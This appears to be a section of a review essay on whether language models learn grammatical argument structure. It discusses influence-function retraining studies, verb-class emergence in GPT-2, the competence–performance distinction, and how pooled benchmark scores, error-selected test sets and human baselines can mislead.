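Misra and Mahowald had to guess which sentences were relevant before removing them. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, let a calculation pick them. An influence function estimates how some measure *f* of the model's behaviour would change if training sentence *i* were missing:

$$\Delta f\approx\frac{u^{\top}H^{-1}v_i}{N}$$

Here Δ*f* is the change in the measure *f*, *v* is the direction in which the sentence pushes the model's weights, *u* is the direction that changes *f* fastest, *N* is the number of training sentences, and *H* describes how the training loss curves around the final weights. A sentence has a large influence if *v* lines up with *u*. Dai and colleagues defined *f* as the model's preference for the acceptable sentence in BLiMP pairs.

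One experiment covered 15 grammatical phenomena, including passives, using models of 67 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. For each phenomenon, the researchers filtered out sentences that contained it, took the 60,000 most influential of the rest (2.5% of the corpus), and retrained without them. Accuracy always fell further than when they removed random sentences of the same length and similar word frequency. The extra drop ranged from 3 to 44 points, with a median of 12. Removing the influential sentences for one phenomenon usually barely changed accuracy on the others.

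The training sentence "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves" helped with the test sentence "A lot of patients who can sell some couch didn't investigate themselves". It has the same pronoun and a simpler subject. The influential sentences often shared part of the tested pattern's structure, but only slightly more of its vocabulary than random sentences did. For the five phenomena with enough direct examples, including passives, removing 60,000 direct examples did less damage than removing 60,000 influential sentences without the pattern. This may be partly because plenty of direct examples remained.

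The weakest phenomena lost the most accuracy. Dai and colleagues infer that performance on them depends on a small set of sentences or on fragile surface patterns. Accuracy on one phenomenon involving "only" looked secure at 82% but fell 42 points further than in the control. However, the test pairs share templates with the pairs that Dai and colleagues used to select the sentences, so part of the drop may reflect preferences about those templates rather than the grammar in general.

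### Verb classes or single verbs first

A model could learn verbs one at a time and only later treat "give", "sell" and "grant" alike, or it could form the class first and then learn how each verb behaves. Jian and Manning (2026), in *Humans and transformer LMs*, tested which happens in GPT-2 small (2019), using copies that other researchers had saved at 450 points during its training. They compared verbs from different classes that take the same preposition. After "sold the house to the", a recipient such as "family" is likely, while after "walked to the", a place such as "airport" is likely.

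For each verb they averaged the model's next-word probabilities over real sentences. They then measured how far apart two verbs' averages, *P* and *Q*, were:

$$D_{JS}(P,Q)=\tfrac12\sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{M(x)}+\tfrac12\sum_x Q(x)\log\frac{Q(x)}{M(x)},\qquad M=\tfrac12(P+Q)$$

The divergence between two verbs is 0 when the model expects exactly the same words after both. Verbs of giving began to diverge from verbs of motion 50 training steps before verbs within either class diverged from one another. For verbs like "speak with" and verbs like "spray with", divergence between the classes and within them began at the same time. Individual verbs then continued to diverge until the end of training. In a simple model that only counts the words near each verb, differences between individual verbs appeared before differences between classes.

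The verb classes' 50-step lead over single verbs, in a run of 400,000 steps, may partly reflect how Jian and Manning measured each. They detected classes with a significance test over many pairs of verbs, which can pick up a tiny but consistent difference, and single verbs by a rise in the average. But single verbs did not come first in either comparison. The distinction between verbs that take an object and verbs that don't emerged first, within 100 steps, followed by the verb classes and, after about 1,000 steps, relative clauses. Jian and Manning acknowledge that this order may simply follow how common each pattern is.

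If GPT-2 small is typical, seeing few examples of a verb should do a model little harm when the verb behaves like the rest of its class, and more harm when the verb is an exception. "Donate" would then be harder to learn than an equally rare verb that allows both dative patterns.

### Architecture and training objective

Renduchintala and Bhatia showed that one architecture can learn most of the weak patterns when retrained, but they did not test whether another would need fewer examples. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) compares Transformers and LSTMs trained on corpora stripped of the constructions that BLiMP tests. The Transformers predicted ordinary text better, but the LSTMs generalised to the missing constructions equally well. On COGS, by contrast, parsers with built-in rules for combining phrases handled structures that T5 almost never got right. Architecture may therefore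 matter most when it supplies those rules directly.

Training a model to predict the next word lowers the probability of every word that did not come next, so in principle it can teach the model to avoid "Tommy laughed Mary". To check whether this happens, Wang and colleagues tested their models just before and just after each batch of training text that contained a sentence like "Tommy made Mary laugh". The probabilities of the two wordings mostly moved in the same direction, as they would if the models treated the wordings as related. Wang and colleagues suggest that a learner may also need information about the situation to recognise when either wording would have worked.

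Adding a second training objective doesn't reliably help. In *Better Boundary Prediction Does Not Guarantee Better Structural Representation*, Zhou, Frohmann and colleagues (2026) gave T5 (2020), GPT-2 (2019) and BERT (2018) extra training in restoring missing punctuation, on the theory that punctuation marks the edges of phrases. The models improved by 10 to 16 points at restoring it, but their F1 on semantic role labelling fell by 0.1 to 0.4 points. The extra text was all financial news, and T5 also got worse overall when it continued its ordinary training on the same articles, so the new objective may not have caused the losses. Lindemann and colleagues had more success on SLOG when they trained T5 to rearrange the grammar of sentences. That task requires a model to tell the subject from the object, which is often unnecessary for placing a comma correctly.

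## What a benchmark score shows about linguistic competence

Researchers can change the training data to find out what causes a failure, but that doesn't show whether the model lacks knowledge of the language. A person can know a rule and still break it, and linguists have distinguished between competence and performance in this way since 1965.

### Knowledge and use

Noam Chomsky, in *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, the use of that language. Performance would reflect competence directly only in an ideal speaker with no memory limits, distractions or slips. Real speakers make false starts and change plans in mid-sentence, so linguists must infer speakers' competence from imperfect evidence.

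Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, applies the distinction between performance and competence to machines. Infants drop their toys as if they knew nothing of gravity, but they stare longer at an object that floats without support, so they evidently expect it to fall. Poor motor control explains the dropping. Removing an obstacle to performance can also confirm a difference in competence. Chimpanzees can't pronounce English, so researchers taught one, Nim, sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar.

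Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, define competence without reference to human knowledge, as a system's computational capacity to meet a standard under ideal conditions. Researchers readily point out that a model can score well without competence, like a student who cheats. They less often consider that it can score badly despite competence, like a student who panics. Millière and Rathkopf describe three causes of such failures:

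- The task may demand an unrelated skill. Models often do worse when asked which of "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied" is better English than when researchers compare the two sentences' probabilities.
- The model may have too little computation available, as when it has to answer without writing out any reasoning.
- One process inside the model may interfere with another. Some small networks learned a general method for a type of addition while memorised answers were still getting in its way.

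Any failure could be blamed on an unnamed obstacle, so the claim that a model has a hidden competence needs limits. The claim is convincing when someone removes the obstacle and the model succeeds.

Mahowald, Blank and colleagues (2023), in *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*, distinguish formal from functional competence. Formal competence is knowledge of a language's rules and statistical regularities, for instance that "The dogs in my bedroom" takes "are". Functional competence is the ability to use language in real situations, which also requires reasoning, knowledge of the world and social skill. They base this distinction on evidence from the human brain. The areas that process sentences don't respond to arithmetic or computer code, and some people who have lost almost all language can still play chess. They judge that language models are near human level in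 formal competence in English but patchy in functional competence.

*Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) classes syntax and word meaning as formal and world knowledge as functional. Argument structure is then mostly formal, since the resistance of "donate" to the double-object pattern is a fact about English, not about donating. But many tests mix formal and functional knowledge. Deciding whether crumbs move when someone eats them off a table, for example, requires some knowledge of eating. The favourable verdict on models' formal ability also fits argument structure less well than it fits most of grammar. Mahowald and colleagues date strong formal ability to models of about the size of GPT-2, yet GPT-2 large (2019) scored 12 points below people on BLiMP's argument-structure section.

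### How a pooled score misleads in both directions

Suppose a test has 1,000 items. A model gets 96% of the 950 ordinary ones right and 20% of the 50 with a rare argument structure. That makes 912 + 10 = 922 correct answers, or 92.2%. If *h* is the share of hard items and *a* is the accuracy on each kind,

$$\text{score}=(1-h)\,a_{\text{easy}}+h\,a_{\text{hard}}$$

Doubling the accuracy on rare structures to 40% would raise the score to only 93.2%. With 1,000 items, chance can move a score of this size by about 1.7 points either way, so nobody could be confident that the model had improved. A score of 92.2% is also compatible with any accuracy on the hard items. The model would get the same score if it got all of them wrong and 97.1% of the easy ones right, or all of them right and 91.8% of the easy ones.

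The score also depends on *h*, which reflects the choice of test sentences. If 30% of the items had rare structures, the same model would score 73.2%. A labeller like CN-22 can therefore do well on OntoNotes and badly on PB-Unseen.

Researchers make the opposite error if they keep only the items that the model gets wrong. This model missed 38 easy items and 40 hard ones, so it scores 0% on the resulting 78-item test, even though nearly half the items are ordinary sentences. A second model with the same accuracy on both kinds of item, but unrelated mistakes, would get about 36 of the 38 and 8 of the 40 right, for a score of 57%. The two models are equally good, so the whole gap comes from how the researchers picked the items.

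Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, points out that any model that makes mistakes can score 0% on a test built from those mistakes, and so can a person. Careful annotators sometimes disagree with the majority because the label is a matter of judgement, and a careful annotator would score 0% on a test made only of those items. Bowman therefore considers absolute scores on such tests meaningless as measures of ability, though other researchers have cited them as evidence that models ignore negation.

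He also objects to using old results as evidence about current systems. In a sample of ten 2021 conference papers that analysed pretrained models, none covered a model released after the summer of 2019, and five covered only BERT. This matters for argument structure too, because the most striking failures on swapped sentences were found in BERT, a 2018 model.

A separate score for each phenomenon avoids the pooling problem. Chen and Gao (2022), in *CURRICULUM*, assembled inference tests for 36 phenomena, including verb alternations. They found that models that scored about 90% on MNLI, such as RoBERTa (2019), couldn't do the reasoning that many of the phenomena require. They also sorted the items for each phenomenon by difficulty, measured by how much a fine-tuned model gains from reading the item:

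$$\text{PVI}=\log_2 P(\text{label}\mid\text{item})-\log_2 P(\text{label}\mid\text{no item})$$

If a model gives the right label a probability of 1/3 without the item and 0.9 with it, the item's value is 1.4 bits. If the item lowers the probability to 0.1, its value is −1.7 bits, and it counts as hard. Models could transfer between easy and hard items on only 8 of the 36 phenomena. But this method also selects items by a model's errors, though less crudely, so the hard items will tend to include more mislabeled ones.

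### Scores above the human baseline

By 2023, the best systems scored above people on six of the ten tasks in SuperGLUE, a popular collection of language-understanding tests. Tedeschi, Bos and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, examined how the organisers had arrived at the human scores. ("NLU" is natural language understanding.)

| Task | People | Best of the top five systems | How the human score was measured |
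|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no questions about a passage | 89.0 | 92.4 | Majority vote of five workers on 100 items, 3% of the test set |
| Textual entailment, a form of inference | 93.6 | 96.0 | Majority vote of five workers on 500 of 3,000 items |
| Questions about several sentences | 81.8 | 89.6 | Majority vote of four annotators on the whole test set |
| Filling a gap in a news summary | 91.7 | 96.4 | Crowd workers paid $3.60 an hour |
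| Whether a word has the same sense in two sentences | 80.0 | 77.7 | Average of individual scores on 300 of 1,400 items |

The systems answered every test item, but most of the people did not. A score of 89% on 100 items has a margin of error of about six points either way, so the system's lead on the yes-or-no questions may not be real. The rows also measure different things, because a majority vote usually scores higher than the average voter.

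Some of the official answers are wrong. For one question about what changes an object's motion, the answer key marks "Mass of the object" as correct and "The object's mass" as incorrect. A system can match such a label by learning an annotator's odd habits from the training data, while a careful person will lose the point.

Tedeschi and colleagues also point out that test sets mix easy and hard items in unknown proportions, so nobody can tell how much of a model's accuracy comes from the easy ones. Some test items overlap with the training data. On a set of factual questions, BART (2020) scored 76% on those that overlapped with its training data but below 2% when neither the question nor its answer had appeared there.

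Tedeschi and colleagues conclude that the evidence doesn't support claims of superhuman understanding, but doesn't show that people are better either. They mostly analyse systems fine-tuned for each task. ChatGPT, which they mention only briefly, scored well below people on several of the same tasks at the time.

### Heuristics, graded patterns and fluent use

Many researchers take failures on rare structures as evidence that models rely on shallow heuristics. The best support for this is that the failures are regular. BERT accepted every passive in HANS, whether or not the second sentence followed from the first. If a system understood passives but made occasional errors, those errors would be scattered. Lappin (2026), in *LLM and Human Modes of Representation*, makes a similar argument about inference in general. Models score high on sentences like those in training, but their scores fall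 quickly on others. He takes this as a sign of powerful pattern recognition rather than deeper reasoning.

Merlo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Blackbird Language Matrices*, add that models need enormous amounts of text to learn what people learn from far less. To connect "The truck was loaded with hay" to "The hay was loaded on the truck", a learner has to find the phrases, match each one's grammatical position to its role, and notice that the two roles swap positions. Merlo and colleagues test this with puzzles in which a system reads a sequence of sentences and chooses the next one. Each wrong option breaks a particular rule, so a mistake shows what the system missed. Their results are more favorable to models than their argument suggests. Simple networks that used language models' representations of the sentences solved the puzzles fairly well by detecting systematic patterns.

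Regular failures can also disappear under better conditions. Lappin describes a 2022 experiment by Lakretz and colleagues on sentences such as "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are for his car". Versions of GPT-2 and RoBERTa (both 2019) were almost perfect without "near the cabinet" and below chance with it. Lampinen then noted that the people in such experiments had received instructions and practice, while the models had received neither. With two solved examples in the prompt, a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla (2022) did at least as well as people. This undermines generalizing from GPT-2's failure to language models as a whole, but it doesn't show that GPT-2 already had the competence, because Lampinen changed the model as well as the prompt.

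Weissweiler, Mahowald and Goldberg (2025), in *Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules*, argue that many of these tests apply the wrong standard. They see a language as a vast network of constructions, from single words to sentence patterns, each sensitive to frequency, similarity and context. General rules would allow many sentences that speakers reject, such as "Explain him the problem" and "The tall winds hit the afraid boy". They also miss shared meanings, such as a green light meaning permission to go. Even simple inferences don't always carry over to sentences that look alike. If Anne is more cheerful than Bob, Bob is less cheerful than Anne, but "Anne is more cheerful than careful" doesn't imply that careful is less cheerful than Anne.

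Some apparent errors may be behaviour that people share. In COGS, a model that has learned "Jane gave the cake to John" is supposed to extend the verb to "Jane gave John the cake", but speakers' choice between the two patterns varies with the verb, the context and the dialect. In inference tests, the correct answer may be "contradiction" where a listener would look for a sensible reading. For example, someone who hears "The boy is depressed; the boy is not depressed" may conclude that his doctors disagree. Changing the standard of comparison can reverse a result. Dentella and colleagues found that models agreed poorly with fixed labels of "grammatical" and "ungrammatical", but Hu and colleagues found a strong correlation when they compared graded scores from models with graded human judgements of the same sentences.

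This is a good reply where people's judgements are themselves graded, as with the dative verbs in DAIS. It doesn't work for "The actor paid the doctor", since no English speaker thinks that the doctor paid. It also doesn't justify GPT-4o's (2024) reading of "I bought the apples fresh" as if the buying had made them fresh. A theory that gives each construction its own meaning predicts that a competent speaker will distinguish sentences where the adjective describes the object's state during the action from sentences where it describes the result.

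Borchmann (2025), in *Language Models Model Language*, goes further and rejects competence as a standard. He follows the Polish linguist Witold Mańczak, who defined language as everything that people say and write. On this view, rules are frequent patterns and exceptions are rare ones. Borchmann takes the success of language models as confirmation, because they produce coherent text from statistics alone, which no generative grammar has managed. A failure on a rare structure would mean only that the model has estimated the rare part of the language badly, and more text should fix it. But this definition does not cover sentences that nobody has said or written. People who had only heard "The wolf blorked the clock" would still know who did what in "The clock was blorked by the wolf", and we need some account of how they know before we can say what the model should have learned.

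Lupyan (2025), in *Large language models have learned to use language*, argues that fluent use is enough to show linguistic competence. Critics had faulted models for failing to draw the tree structure that one grammatical theory assigns to a sentence. Lupyan replies that his five-year-old is a highly competent speaker who can't draw one either. He argues that language is for doing things such as informing, persuading and cooperating, and that models do these well enough to pass as human in conversation. Models can also do some of what linguists ask for. In an informal experiment, GPT-5 (2025) matched adults at inventing sentences that were grammatical but meaningless. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) reports that the latest versions of ChatGPT and Claude also did very well on one of the critics' stranger prompts, which introduces "glart" as a word for both a group of aliens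 and the act of pleasing.

Lupyan is right that drawing syntax trees is a poor test of language use, but working out who paid whom is a large part of using language. Fluency, like any pooled score, can also hide failures on hard sentences, because most sentences in a conversation are easy. Writers can choose which sentences to write, so a model may never produce a structure it misreads, and its readers will not notice the failure.

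Models can also succeed by a method unlike ours. Lappin concludes that they process language very differently from people, partly because they keep much more of a text available at once. Millière and Rathkopf argue that such a difference doesn't count against competence. A network that adds numbers by an unfamiliar method can still add if the method is general, but not if it only looks up memorised sums. Competence therefore depends on whether the method works on new cases, which only tests outside the familiar range can show.

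### What a fair test needs

Comparing models with people requires both to answer the same items under comparable conditions. Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025), in *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures*, gave people and 31 models the same questions about seven kinds of difficult sentence. Each sentence had an easier counterpart. For the sentence about the chef in the table, it was "The chef which was hired last month worked overtime". The table shows the percentage of correct answers on four of the difficult kinds, and the last column gives the reported gain from a higher reasoning setting.

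| Sentence | Question | People | GPT-5 (2025), low effort | GPT-5, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods. | Did the man hunt the deer? (No) | 13% | 32% | 87% |
| The chef hired last month worked overtime. | Did the chef hire someone? (No) | 42% | 65% | 94% |
| The man that the teacher that the student liked called sat. | Who did the student like? (The teacher) | 32% | 98% | 98% |
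| The banker that the barber praised climbed the mountain. | Did the barber climb the mountain? (No) | 37% | 100% | 99% |

The sentences in the first two rows lead readers to a wrong interpretation that they then have to abandon. The 32% score on the first row reflects a limit on computation at least in part, because people did worse and the same model reached 87% when it could reason for longer. Without the human scores for comparison, 32% would look like a serious gap in competence. Across all seven kinds of sentence, GPT-5 averaged 88.9% at high effort and people averaged 28.3%. But people saw each sentence one word at a time, for 400 milliseconds a word, and had five seconds to answer. They would surely have done better with the whole sentence in front of them, so these figures don't show that GPT-5 knows more English than its users.

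The first row also shows why labels need to be clear. The sentence doesn't say what the man hunted, so some of the 87% of people who didn't answer "no" may have reasonably guessed that it was the deer instead of misreading the grammar.

Minimal-pair tests have similar problems. *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (2026) examines the errors behind low scores on particular sets. In three of BLiMP's argument-structure sets, the good and bad sentences use different, arbitrary verbs, such as "investigate" in the good ones and "boast about" in the bad. Some sentences labelled bad are acceptable on another reading. Because prepositions are common, bad sentences that contain them can get a high probability whatever the model has learned about the verb. Weissweiler and colleagues recommend sentences adapted from real text, with human ratings of how natural each one sounds. Tedeschi and colleagues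 want every annotator's answer published so that readers can see which items people dispute.

A test should also use more than one prompt format. Amouyal and colleagues used eight prompts for each model, varying the instructions and the order of the solved examples. On control verbs, the same small model showed opposite patterns of error under two of the formats, so using either one alone would have supported a confident but wrong conclusion.

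Claims about a type of model, rather than one trained copy, require several training runs because scores can vary widely between runs, as BERT's did on swapped sentences. Nobody outside OpenAI can retrain GPT-5, so outside researchers who find a failure can attribute it only to GPT-5. They need more evidence to conclude that transformers in general can't do the task.

### Which designs support which conclusions

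Even a well-run test answers only some questions.

| Design | What a low score supports | What a high score supports |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary held-out sentences | The model is weak even on familiar kinds of sentence | It handles common sentences; rare ones remain unknown |
| Items chosen by a property, with matched easy items | The property makes sentences harder for the model | It handles the property, at least with these words |
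| Items chosen because a model failed | Little about ability, though the errors are worth reading | Another model makes different mistakes |
| A structure left out of training | The network doesn't extend its training data in this way by default | It generalises to structures it hasn't met |
| Probabilities of minimal pairs | It prefers the wrong sentence, perhaps because of the words or the topic | It prefers the right one, perhaps for the same reasons |
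| Invented verbs | Its skill with real verbs depends partly on having seen them | It has a general pattern, or treats the new verb like a known one |
| A probe of hidden states | Little, since the probe may be at fault | The information is present, but the model may not use it |
| Retraining without certain sentences | Those sentences helped | It can learn the pattern from other text |

By these standards, the finding about BERT and passives is strong, because McCoy and colleagues chose items that share a property, tested people on them and repeated the training 100 times. But it applies only to BERT after training on MNLI, because adding better training examples changed the model's answers.

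The evidence that GPT-4o confuses constructions with their lookalikes is weaker because it rests on a single annotator, some debatable labels and one question format. The gap between GPT-4o and that annotator is large enough to take seriously, but we would need a second format and a wider group of annotators to show that the model can't tell the two apart and that the wording of the question didn't cause its errors.
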